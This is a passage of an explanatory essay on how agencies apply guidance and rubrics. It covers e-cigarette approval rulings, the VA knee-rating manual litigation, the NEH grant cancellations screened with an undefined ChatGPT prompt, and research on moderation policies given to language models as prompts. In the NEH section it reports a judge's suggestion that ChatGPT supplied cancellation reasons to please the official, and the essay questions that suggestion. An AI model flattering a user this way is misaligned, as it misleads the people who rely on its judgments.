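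The ruling in *NicQuid* may not change which products reach shops. Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the winning companies, notes in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026) that the court authorised no products and did not forbid the FDA to consider comparisons. The agency could adopt the same standard through notice and comment. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) expected the FDA to appeal. The agency had already described its approach in draft guidance in March 2026, about five and a half years after the application deadline.

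### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

A company that disagrees with guidance could ignore it and argue its case, but few do. To find out why, the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. He concludes in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* that most of the pressure to comply comes from the way regulation is organised.

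The pressure to follow an agency's guidance is strongest when a company needs approval before it can act. An e-cigarette maker can't lawfully sell a new product until the FDA authorizes it, so disputing the guidance costs the company months of sales even if it eventually wins. Following the guidance is usually cheaper. A hospital that needs an agency to pay its claims faces the same pressure.

Companies that deal with one agency for years also want to keep its trust. A bank that disputes a minor piece of guidance may worry that examiners will look harder at everything else. Compliance officers tend to favour following guidance, because their job is to keep the firm out of trouble and their standing depends on regulators taking them seriously. Where no approval is needed, companies have more room to resist, but they still risk losing money and damaging their reputation in an enforcement case,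 and even a small chance of a ruinous penalty can be enough to persuade them to comply.

Agencies could relieve the pressure by allowing exceptions, but officials told Parrillo that they often don't, partly because considering a request takes staff time. If an agency lets one company depart from the guidance, its competitors will ask for the same treatment or complain of favouritism, so officials who want to be fair have a reason to be rigid. Front-line staff who work from manuals, such as those who decide veterans' disability claims, are in an even harder position.

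Parrillo's interviews are good evidence of how these pressures work, since people on different sides described them, but weaker evidence of how common each one is. The interviewees were not a random sample, and officials are unlikely to volunteer that they issued guidance to avoid rulemaking. Still, his account explains how guidance can bind in practice even when everyone sincerely regards it as optional.

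### Speed and advance warning against the charge of evasion

Supporters of guidance can cite the overtime dispute to show why speed matters. If the Labor Department was right in 2010 that it had misread the regulation, waiting for public comment would have left loan officers without overtime for months or years longer. But skipping public comment had also let the department make the mistake in 2006, if it was one, and employers had to adjust their payrolls both times.

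Consistency is a stronger defence. The FDA received applications for more than six million e-cigarette products, and without a shared standard, the result could have depended on who reviewed the application. But a published standard would make reviews as consistent as an internal memo would, so this argument supports having a standard more than it supports keeping it from applicants.

Guidance also gives people advance warning. Holding agencies to every phrase of it could discourage them from writing it, much as a duty to seek comments could. But under *Wages*, an agency can publish advice so heavily qualified that applicants can't depend on it. A company that spends its money on the wrong evidence because of such advice may be worse off than if the agency had published nothing.

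*Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, makes the familiar charge of evasion and adds that agencies have used guidance to avoid enforcing existing laws. Whatever the motive, Parrillo's findings support the complaint about the effects, because the right to disobey guidance is of no practical use to a company that can't risk disobeying it.

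People on the other side of the e-cigarette debate also object to lax guidance. In July 2026, pediatricians, public health groups and parents sued the FDA over a new enforcement policy. They allege that it allows e-cigarettes onto the market without the review Congress required, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*.

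## Veterans' knee ratings: a staff manual challenged in court

The closest legal parallel to a grading rubric is the schedule that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses to rate disabilities. Staff compare a veteran's medical evidence with written criteria and assign a percentage meant to reflect lost earning capacity. For years, the regulation rated an unstable knee at 10% if the instability was "slight", 20% if "moderate" and 30% if "severe".

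In April 2018 VA defined those words in its staff manual, M21-1, by joint translation, the distance the bones shift against each other when an examiner pushes on the knee. Staff were to treat 0–5 millimetres as slight, 5–10 as moderate and 10–15 as severe. The regulation did not change, so a veteran who read only the regulation would not have known that a measurement now decided the rating.

### From a proposed regulation to a manual

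VA had first proposed using measurements in August 2017, through notice and comment. It called the three words subjective and vague, and acknowledged that they had led to inconsistent ratings (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2017). It proposed replacing them with medical grades of instability, set at 0–5, 6–10 and 11 or more millimetres. For most kinds of instability, a veteran would also need a prescribed brace or walking aid to get any rating, and the top rating would require both, as well as an operation that had failed to stabilise the knee.

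According to the veterans who later sued, several people who commented on the proposal objected to the measurement. The commenters argued that the result depended on how hard the examiner pressed, and that a distance in millimetres did not show how much function a veteran had lost. VA did not adopt the proposal, but eight months after publishing it, VA put the millimetre measurements in the manual.

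Judge Dyk (2020), in *NOVA v. Secretary of Veterans Affairs*, described the manual's method as nearly identical to the proposed one. The two methods used nearly identical bands of knee movement, but their ratings could differ greatly. A veteran whose knee moved 12 millimetres and who had no prescribed brace or walking aid would not have qualified for even a 10% rating under the proposal, but qualified for 30% under the manual.

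By the time the Department of Veterans Affairs changed the regulation in November 2020, it had accepted one of the objections. It agreed in its *Schedule for Rating Disabilities* (2020) that measuring translation could add "an unintended amount of subjectivity". It dropped the millimetre measurements and based the rating on the state of the ligament, whether the knee remained unstable, and whether a medical provider had prescribed a brace or walking aid.

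Suppose a veteran has a partly torn ligament, her knee gives way on the stairs several times a week, and a doctor has prescribed a brace. An examiner measures 4 millimetres of movement. Her rating depends on which text VA applies:

| Text | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old regulation, without the manual | 10% or 20% | Staff could call the instability slight or moderate |
| 2017 proposal | 10% | Lowest grade of movement, with a prescribed brace |
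| 2018 manual | 10% | 4 mm counts as slight |
| Regulation in force from February 2021 | 20% | Partial tear, persistent instability and a prescribed brace |

If a second examiner pressed harder and measured 6 millimetres, the veteran's rating under the manual would rise from 10% to 20%. It would stay at 10% under the proposal and at 20% under the new regulation.

The manual made ratings more consistent in one respect, because two staff members who read "4 mm" would reach the same answer. But it also made the result depend more on the examiner, and it gave no weight to how often the knee buckled. Turning an AI judge's rubric into a fixed checklist carries a similar risk.

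### When is a knee replacement a "prosthetic replacement"?

VA had also narrowed the meaning of a more valuable rating. Its regulation gave veterans a 100% rating for a year after "prosthetic replacement" of the knee joint, and at least 30% afterwards. Michael Hudgens, an Army veteran, had received a partial replacement, in which surgeons replace only the damaged part of the joint. VA refused him the 100% rating, saying the regulation covered only total replacements.

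Hudgens's appeal reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears veterans' cases. In July 2015, twelve days before its last brief was due, VA published guidance stating that "prosthetic replacement" meant a total replacement, and called this its "longstanding interpretation". Yet by one count, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals within VA, had read the term to include partial replacements in 11 of its 14 earlier decisions on the point.

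The Federal Circuit ruled for Hudgens in 2016. VA responded by telling staff, through the manual, to keep applying its narrower reading to claims filed on or after 16 July 2015, the date of the guidance. A veteran with a partial replacement whose claim was filed on 15 July and still pending could get the one-year 100% rating, but one who filed a day later could not.

### The *Gray* case and the manual as a shield

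The National Organization of Veterans' Advocates (NOVA), whose members include veterans and the lawyers who represent them, challenged both knee rules in January 2020. It used a statute that lets people contest certain VA rules directly in the Federal Circuit, without first taking an individual claim through years of appeals. But the court's precedents excluded rules that VA had placed in its manual from this direct review.

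One of those precedents concerned Robert Gray, who had served in Da Nang Harbour during the Vietnam War. Congress had made it easier for veterans who served in Vietnam to get compensation for diseases linked to the herbicide Agent Orange. VA extended this help to people who had served on Vietnam's inland waterways, but did not count Da Nang Harbour as one. Gray persuaded a lower court that VA had drawn the line arbitrarily. He later challenged a rule in the manual on the same subject, but a Federal Circuit panel held in 2017 that it had no power to review the rule.

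The panel relied on how federal law sorts agency documents. One provision requires agencies to publish "interpretations of general applicability" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and another requires them to make staff manuals available to the public. The statute on direct challenges mentions the first provision but not the second, and the court treated the two as mutually exclusive. On that reading, it could not directly review a rule in a manual, whatever the rule's effect.

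In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Gray's lawyers (Hill, Brewer and colleagues) told the Supreme Court that this let VA avoid direct review by choosing where to publish a rule. Gray could still appeal the denial of his own claim, but the lawyers pointed out that the Board took more than five and a half years on average to resolve such cases, and that some veterans died waiting. The Court vacated the panel's decision in 2019 and the case ended as moot, but an earlier decision with the same reasoning, *Disabled American Veterans* (2017), remained in force.

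### Why the court could review a rule that did not bind the Board

In December 2020 the Federal Circuit overruled both decisions. It heard the case en banc, with all its available active judges, because the usual three-judge panel generally can't overturn the court's precedent.

By then the government had conceded that the two publication provisions overlap and that VA couldn't avoid review merely by putting a rule in the manual. It argued instead that a manual rule wasn't one of "general applicability" because it didn't bind the whole agency. Staff in VA's regional offices, who decide claims first, must follow the manual. The Board, which hears appeals, must discuss relevant parts of the manual but may depart from them.

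Dyk answered that the phrase refers to the members of the public whom a rule affects, not to the officials who must obey it. Since the 1930s, Congress had used the phrase to distinguish rules for a class of people from orders addressed to named individuals. The measurement rule was general because it covered every veteran who filed a claim for an unstable knee at a regional office.

The rule also had to be "final", meaning that VA had finished deciding and that legal consequences followed. VA headquarters had approved the measurement rule and staff had to apply it, so the decision was complete even though VA could change it later. The government objected that the rule had no effect on a veteran until someone decided a claim, and that the Board could then correct any mistake.

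That objection did not account for how few claims reach the Board. VA completed more than 1.3 million disability rating claims in 2019, while the Board received 78,344 appeals, or about six for every hundred claims. The comparison is rough because appeals often concern claims from earlier years, but it supports the court's view that, for most veterans, the decision made under the manual was final. VA had also asked courts in other cases to defer to the manual's reading of its regulations, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the manual had no legal consequences.

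The court held that VA should have published the measurement rule in the Federal Register, and that veterans could ask a court to review it. The ruling did not require VA to take public comments on an interpretive rule like this one, and NOVA had not argued that it should.

### How an association sued on behalf of its members

NOVA is an organisation and has no knee rating of its own, so it had to show that the rules harmed someone it could represent. Under a doctrine called associational standing, an organisation may sue if at least one member could have sued alone, the case fits the organisation's purpose, and the court can decide it without examining each member's circumstances.

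In its first petition, NOVA said only that many of its members were veterans whom the rules affected. An earlier Federal Circuit decision had accepted a showing about as limited. The en banc court overruled that part of the decision and required NOVA to identify a member with an actual or potential claim that the particular rule would affect.

NOVA met that requirement with statements from three veterans, which it submitted before the ruling when the court asked about standing. Michael Regis had been diagnosed with knee instability and was seeking benefits. Andrew Tangen had received a 10% rating five months after the measurement rule took effect. Peter Cianchetta had received a partial knee replacement and expected VA to deny him the 100% rating. NOVA moved to add the three as parties, saying it wanted to remove any doubt about standing (National Organization of Veterans' Advocates, 2020),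 though the court later said NOVA would have had standing without adding them.

The government pointed out that none of the three had a relevant claim pending at a regional office when NOVA first sued. The court found that a pending claim was unnecessary, because people can often challenge a rule before an agency applies it to them. Regis faced a real risk of a lower rating and didn't have to wait for a denial. NOVA easily met the other two requirements, since it existed to help veterans obtain benefits and the court could decide whether the rules were lawful without examining any individual veteran's knee.

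The court also struck down its own 60-day deadline for such challenges because it conflicted with the six years Congress allowed. NOVA had sued 20 months after the measurement rule appeared. Under the 60-day limit, a veteran whose knee failed in the third month would have been too late to challenge the rule directly.

### The withdrawal and the 2022 decision

VA withdrew the measurement rule on 21 January 2021, six weeks after the en banc decision. It had already announced a new regulation that did not use millimetre measurements, so the lawsuit may have sped up the withdrawal without being its only cause.

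When a three-judge panel considered the merits, both sides agreed that the challenge to the measurement rule was moot. NOVA still asked the court to declare that the rule had been invalid from the start. Judge Cunningham (2022), in *NOVA v. Secretary of Veterans Affairs*, replied that the court had no authority to decide a moot question. Although the rule had governed claims for almost three years, the case ended without a ruling on whether 4 millimetres was a lawful definition of "slight".

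The dispute over partial replacements was not moot, because staff were applying VA's narrower reading to older claims. The panel reviewed the 2015 guidance instead of the manual provision, which only repeated it, and set the guidance aside. VA had used the guidance to add a note limiting the regulation to total replacements, without public comment. It then argued that the note made the regulation clear, which Cunningham called circular. VA had adopted the regulation through notice and comment, so under *Perez* it had to amend the regulation the same way.

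The panel also refused to defer to VA's reading because it conflicted with most of the Board's earlier decisions. It then applied a rule of interpretation that resolves doubt in a veteran's favour. Judge Prost dissented, arguing that the guidance could not have unfairly surprised anyone who filed after VA published it, and that earlier Board decisions should not permanently prevent VA from correcting them. Her point about notice is strong for later claimants, but it doesn't explain how VA could add a note to a regulation without following the procedure for amending one.

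By then VA had limited the rating to total replacements in the proper way, by issuing a regulation in November 2020. When a commenter asked why partial replacements didn't qualify, VA replied that it lacked enough data to justify a temporary rating for them and would consider one if evidence emerged. Public comment changed VA's position on the millimetres but not on partial replacements, though it did prompt an explanation that veterans could dispute.

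### Why supervisors want manuals that bind their staff

VA had a good reason to give staff firm instructions. If two veterans have the same knee problem, and one office calls it slight while another calls it severe, the second veteran gets three times the rating. A manual that staff may ignore would do little to prevent this.

Managers elsewhere in government take the same view. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a 2022 Yale Law Journal note, used manuals, court filings and interviews to study the federal agencies responsible for employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration benefits. Officials at all three believed that guidance had to be able to bind front-line staff for decisions to be consistent and open to scrutiny. But some courts have held that guidance must leave even junior officials free to depart from it. The note argues against this, much as Strauss does,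 on the grounds that binding staff is different from binding the public.

The note proposes that courts consider what the agency could do without the guidance, how much power it has over the people affected, whether they can contest the guidance within the agency, and who its intended readers are. These considerations can conflict, so a manual can be a legitimate tool of supervision and still deserve review by a court. For example, VA wrote the measurement rule for staff and had authority to rate knees without it, but the rule largely determined what veterans received, and contesting it within VA took years.

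However, if people could sue over any edit to a manual for six years afterward, managers might delay corrections or give instructions orally. An agency might also make its manual less binding to protect it from challenge, which could make decisions less consistent.

The 2020 decision limits these burdens. A provision that only restates existing law can't be challenged directly, and an association must identify a member who faces real harm from the rule. A challenge to a corrected form number would fail both tests. But the edits staff need most are clarifications of vague words, and those will often change someone's rating.

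Leaving the words undefined can also lead to a court challenge. A legal brief published by the veterans' advocacy site asknod (2025) describes a claim for an unstable knee dating to 2003, to which the old grades still applied. In June 2022 the Board allowed a rating of no more than 10%. Seven months later, the veteran and VA jointly asked a court to vacate that decision because the Board had not defined "slight", "moderate" and "severe".

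## Humanities grants sorted by a ChatGPT question with an undefined term

The US government also relied on an undefined term when it reviewed humanities grants in 2025, but this time it left the interpretation to a language model. Officials were looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and documentaries. One of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The official did not tell ChatGPT what counted as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). In early April the officials cancelled 1,477 grants, including 1,057 that they had labelled as DEI.

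A federal court in New York held the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that show how the officials built their lists.

### How the test grew wider

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI programmes and grants as far as the law allowed. The order also told them to identify everyone who had received federal money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes. It did not define DEI, according to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for the groups that sued.

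NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021. They rated each one high, medium or low for promoting DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", or marked it "N/A" if it promoted none of them.

On 12 March, NEH leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit of the president's office set up to cut spending. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had experience in the humanities or in managing grants. Fox wrote the question for ChatGPT and used it to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "N/A".

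By then the test had changed twice:

| Source of the test | What it asked |
|---|---|
| Executive order | Did the recipient get money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities? |
| NEH staff review | How strongly did the grant promote DEI? |
| Fox's prompt | Did the description "relate at all" to DEI? |

A history of school segregation provides no DEI programme and may not promote one, but it clearly has some relation to DEI. NEH staff could mark it "N/A" and ChatGPT could answer yes, and both be correct, because they were answering different questions. The administration had announced its opposition to DEI, but the much wider test of whether a project had any relation to DEI appeared only in Fox's prompt.

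### Four grants and three meanings of DEI

Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT, according to the American Historical Association. The descriptions came from a spreadsheet and were often only a few sentences long. ChatGPT did not receive the applications or the expert reviews, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not read them.

The prompt required a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. Because the verdict came first, the explanation may only have justified it. The prompt also prohibited the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", yet two of the answers McMahon quotes contain them. Either ChatGPT failed to follow a simple instruction or Fox used more than one version of the prompt.

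When lawyers asked Fox how ChatGPT had understood "DEI", he replied, "I don't know." Its answers suggest that it had no single definition.

A whaling museum wanted to design an "inclusive" exhibition around a full-size whale skeleton. ChatGPT answered yes, saying that an inclusive experience was "aligned with DEI principles". The description has no other obvious link to DEI, so the word "inclusive" was probably enough to produce that answer. The question asked whether the grant related to DEI "at all", so even a slight link counted. A yes would have been much harder to justify if the question had asked whether the grant's main purpose was to promote DEI.

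The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise recordings of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that making the recordings accessible would promote DEI by "sharing valuable cultural heritage". That explanation mentions no disadvantaged group. If sharing culture with the public counts as DEI, much of what NEH exists to fund also counts.

ChatGPT interpreted "DEI" differently when it assessed two programmes for veterans. One was a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered yes because the series recognised their contributions. The other offered sessions on war literature to veterans and serving troops, with separate forums for residents of West Texas. ChatGPT answered no because that programme "focuses on veterans". In both answers, it seems to have taken DEI to mean attention to an ethnic minority.

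If Fox had defined DEI as training or recruitment meant to increase the representation of minority groups, the answer for all four grants should have been no. If he had defined it as any project about a minority group, only the Chinese American programme should have received a yes. Choosing between those definitions was a policy decision, and Fox left it to ChatGPT for each grant by not defining the term. Another model might have produced a different list, since models' answers vary so much when rules are vague.

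McMahon suggested another explanation: ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it by asking a more neutral question about the same descriptions. ChatGPT did answer no for some grants, and the question's breadth alone may explain the strange answers.

### From ChatGPT's answers to the termination lists

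Before he met NEH's leaders, Fox had also searched grant descriptions, without using ChatGPT, for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels that he admitted were subjective. Fox said he later discarded this list, but the American Historical Association points out that he emailed it to himself on 3 April, the day he finished sending the termination notices. McMahon treated the keyword searches as part of the selection process, but the effect of ChatGPT's answers is easier to trace.

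Fox combined those answers with the staff ratings to produce the list of 1,057 DEI grants. If NEH staff had flagged a grant, the "DEI Rationale" column recorded that. Otherwise, Fox pasted in ChatGPT's explanation word for word. The opinion does not separate the two groups, so 1,057 is not the number of times ChatGPT answered yes.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the list without learning that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. On 1 April he told Fox that the projects staff had marked "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He recommended sparing any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but told him "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation.

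A "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. The officials also cancelled roughly 400 grants without a DEI label because the Biden administration had awarded them and they did not seem to fit the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, including projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Many of the grants that ChatGPT flagged might therefore have lost their funding anyway. Its answers still mattered, because Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list.

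Recipients could not have learned any of this from the termination notice, which cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which described the selection criteria or the use of AI. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

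### Three grounds for the ruling

McMahon decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts. She held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave power over them to NEH's chair, who acts with advice from a council of private citizens, and no statute gives DOGE any role. The government argued, and McDonald testified, that he had made the final decisions. McMahon found this contradicted by his own email and by the fact that Fox had sent the notices and typed McDonald's signature on them. This part of the ruling doesn't depend on AI and would have applied even if Fox had carefully read every application.

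McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment. NEH grants pay for scholars and institutions to express their own ideas, so officials may not withdraw a grant because they dislike its viewpoint. She treated DEI as the viewpoint that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. She also found it unconstitutional that officials had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

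ChatGPT's mistakes did not weaken the free-speech claim, because the constitutional question was why officials had acted. If they cancelled the whaling exhibition because they believed it promoted DEI, they were punishing a viewpoint even though the exhibition didn't express it. A more accurate classifier would have produced a more sensible list, but using that list to cancel grants would still have been unlawful.

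The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. The government must show that any classification by race or religion is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classifications by sex also need a strong justification. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's stated reason rested solely on a protected trait such as race or sex. In one, ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black Americans, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed with that label, explaining, "It's focused on a singular race."

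A possible objection to this part of the ruling is that Fox and ChatGPT were sorting projects by subject, not applicants by race, and a historian of any race can study the Colfax Massacre. McMahon does not dwell on this distinction in her opinion. Her best answer is her comparison of the two veterans' programmes, because the main difference she could see between them was the ancestry of the people they honoured.

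### The government's defence

The government first argued that the cancellations were a contract dispute and that the case therefore belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. McMahon disagreed because the recipients based their claims on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, and asked her to set aside the cancellations, not to order payment.

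On the free-speech claim, the government said that it did not have to subsidise every kind of expression. It relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on abortion counselling in a federal family-planning programme. McMahon replied that Congress itself had restricted that programme's funding, whereas it had told NEH to support work that reflected the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others.

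The government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits. It argued that the court should therefore ask only whether the cancellations had a rational link to a legitimate aim, and it listed following the priorities of an elected administration, rewarding merit, ending preferential treatment and reducing waste. McMahon accepted that these aims could be legitimate in general, but found no evidence that officials had compared the merit of any projects or identified an applicant who had lost out to a less deserving one. She concluded that the cancellations would fail even this easier test.

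Finally, the government played down ChatGPT's role, saying Fox had used it only to examine the descriptions, "bring out the context" and inform the DEI rationale. Fox himself called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon understood this as an attempt to blame ChatGPT for the classifications, and compared it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." The words she quotes from the government's brief are milder, and could mean only that ChatGPT assisted officials who made their own decisions. That reading doesn't help the government either, because the officials would still be responsible.

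McMahon held the government responsible for ChatGPT's answers because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into the lists they used to cancel grants. The government could not identify one case in which Fox had reviewed a "yes" answer, disagreed with it and spared the grant. Under oath, he had also defended some of the most contested answers. Once the government adopted the classifications, she wrote, they became its "own for constitutional purposes".

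Fox had thus let ChatGPT decide what DEI meant, but the government remained legally responsible for the result. Even a careful reviewer might have removed the Boston Pops recordings from the list but left the Colfax documentary on it. That would have corrected an obvious error, but cancelling the documentary's grant would still have been unlawful.

### The remedy and the questions left open

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling. She permanently barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. She did not order immediate payment, so recipients may need a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims if the government refuses to pay. NEH can still end a grant for a lawful reason that applies to that grant.

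The ruling does not prohibit agencies from screening applications or grants with AI. The court did not say whether NEH's chair could lawfully use a language model to find recipients whose financial reports were overdue if staff checked each result before acting, or how much checking would be enough. As a trial court's decision, the ruling also does not bind other courts.

McMahon did not decide whether an agency acts arbitrarily when it relies on a model's interpretation of an undefined term, the question that bears most directly on Fox's prompt. The recipients had argued under the Administrative Procedure Act that the cancellations were arbitrary, but she left that claim undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it and the recipients had already won on other grounds. She also did not decide whether the government should have given notice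 of its method, which was the issue in an Arkansas case about an algorithm.

Manila Bulletin's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. In August 2025, one of the winning groups, the American Council of Learned Societies, had already appealed an earlier order in which McMahon dismissed claims about closed programmes and staff cuts at NEH, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

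## Content moderation rules given to language models as prompts

Some online platforms now moderate posts every day by giving a language model the text of a content policy along with a post, and asking whether the post breaks the rules. Researchers call this "policy-as-prompt". A platform that uses it can change which posts it removes by editing a sentence in the policy.

### From labelled examples to a written prompt

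Until recently, a platform needed several groups of people to turn a policy into automated decisions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Policy specialists wrote detailed guidelines, and annotators tested them on invented scenarios and reported anything unclear. The annotators then labelled large numbers of posts, and engineers used the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts new posts into categories. Such a classifier learns only from the labels and "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

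Suppose a forum decides to allow jokes about fictional violence. Under the old process, annotators would label examples, and they might disagree about a joke in which a film character attacks a real politician. Someone would have to settle the question before engineers retrained and tested the classifier. With policy-as-prompt, a staff member adds "Jokes about fictional violence are allowed" to the prompt, and the model applies the sentence to the next post, whether or not the forum has tested the edit.

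When platforms trained classifiers on posts labeled by people, they often couldn't afford to relabel old posts after a policy changed, so a classifier might go on learning from a rule the platform had abandoned. But one annotator's mistake had little effect among thousands of labels, whereas a badly chosen word in a prompt can affect every post.

OpenAI can update the policies in its internal moderation tool faster than it could retrain a classifier, which helps when a new scam or form of abuse appears. It often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them later. Language models can also find violations that existing systems miss. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's own moderation had caught 12% of the posts that the researchers judged to be violations.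 Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67%, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. Fewer than 30 of the posts broke the rules, so these percentages are imprecise.

Applying several policies at once is harder. In October 2025, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on a test that required a correct verdict under every policy supplied, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better.

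### Small edits and unintended effects

Palla and colleagues tested how the wording of moderation policies affects a model's decisions, using 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform. Moderators had labelled each request as acceptable or as a violation of a particular policy, such as the one on hate. GPT-4o-mini then classified the requests using several versions of the policies that were meant to be equivalent. It was most accurate with a version that had bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one.

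Two other versions, one with only the punctuation changed and one with shorter phrasing, had accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%. Their accuracy differed within individual categories, however, so the model was making different mistakes with each. Larger models were less sensitive to such changes but still affected by them. One of the most capable models tested was about five points more accurate on hate with a version written for human annotators than with the bullet-point version, although its overall accuracy barely differed.

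Majumdar and colleagues found more stability. When they added the reasons behind Bluesky's policy and detailed enforcement rules to prompts that had only short definitions of each violation, 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same. But the enforcement rules roughly halved the number of random posts flagged, and they made the verdicts more accurate. A small share of verdicts can make a large difference to enforcement because most posts break no rules. For example, if a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under the short definitions and only 40 of those under the detailed rules, 96% of its verdicts are unchanged, but the platform removes half as many posts.

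Editing a policy can also affect how a system judges posts that the edit was not meant to cover. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They tested several systems on 300 posts that annotators from the communities concerned had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. One was ShieldGemma, a Google model that estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. When they added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

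With a cut-off of 0.5, a derogatory post that had scored 0.54 might now score 0.48 and stay online, even though the policy still prohibits it. ShieldGemma's overall score improved anyway, because the model had been flagging too many reclaimed uses. ShieldGemma dates from 2024, and newer models may handle exceptions better.

Policy-as-prompt also changes who makes policy. Palla and colleagues point out that engineers, often without training in policy, now choose the wording used to decide cases, while policy specialists have to learn how models respond to wording. Specialists may also start to favour rules that a model can apply easily. A ban on a list of words is easier to apply than a ban on cruelty, but it would remove a victim's post quoting the abuse she received.

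When a removal looks wrong, staff may not be able to tell whether the policy's wording or the model's interpretation caused it. They also have to decide which edits to record. Logging every punctuation change is tedious, but the punctuation test suggests that nobody can identify the harmless edits by reading them.

### When the provider's instructions come first

A community that writes its own moderation prompt controls only part of what the model receives. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the company that made the model puts its instructions at the top, a developer who builds a moderation tool can add more, and the community's rules come below those. If the instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher ones.

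Suppose a forum for gay men allows its members to use a reclaimed slur, but the provider of its moderation model has instructed the model to treat every slur as hate speech. The moderators see only their own rule and could rewrite it many times without learning why the model keeps flagging their members' posts. If the provider later withdraws its instruction, the flags stop even though the forum's rule hasn't changed.

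Neumann and colleagues also worry that volunteer moderators would lose experience if a model made the decisions. By deciding cases themselves, volunteers learn where their rules work badly and discuss how to change them. Volunteers may also start rewording rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that people can't evade it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often a provider's instructions override a community's.

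OpenAI's published rules suggest that direct conflicts over everyday moderation should be uncommon. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fairly small set of hard rules, mostly concerning serious harm and illegal conduct, that developers and users cannot override, and a much larger set of defaults that they can change. A forum's rule against spoilers, for example, is unlikely to conflict with a hard rule. But OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of research and policy on system-level instructions, also found that most providers keep these instructions confidential and can change them at short notice.

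A model's training can influence its verdicts even without a hidden instruction. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested two small open models, Llama and Mistral, which let them rule out any instructions from the provider. When asked to allow or remove 500 medical claims without a policy, Llama removed 31.4% and Mistral removed 62.0%. The researchers then supplied stricter or more lenient policies on medical claims and hate speech. Depending on the model and policy, these reversed between 10.2% and 80.0% of the verdicts that they thought conflicted with the new policy. They interpreted the conflicting verdicts that did not change as resistance.

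That interpretation overstates the problem. The researchers treated every claim a model had initially allowed as conflicting with the stricter policy, but that policy still permitted claims with mainstream scientific support. A model that still allowed "vaccines prevent measles" was following the policy. The gap between 31.4% and 62.0% is better evidence because it shows that models apply different standards to whatever a policy leaves open.

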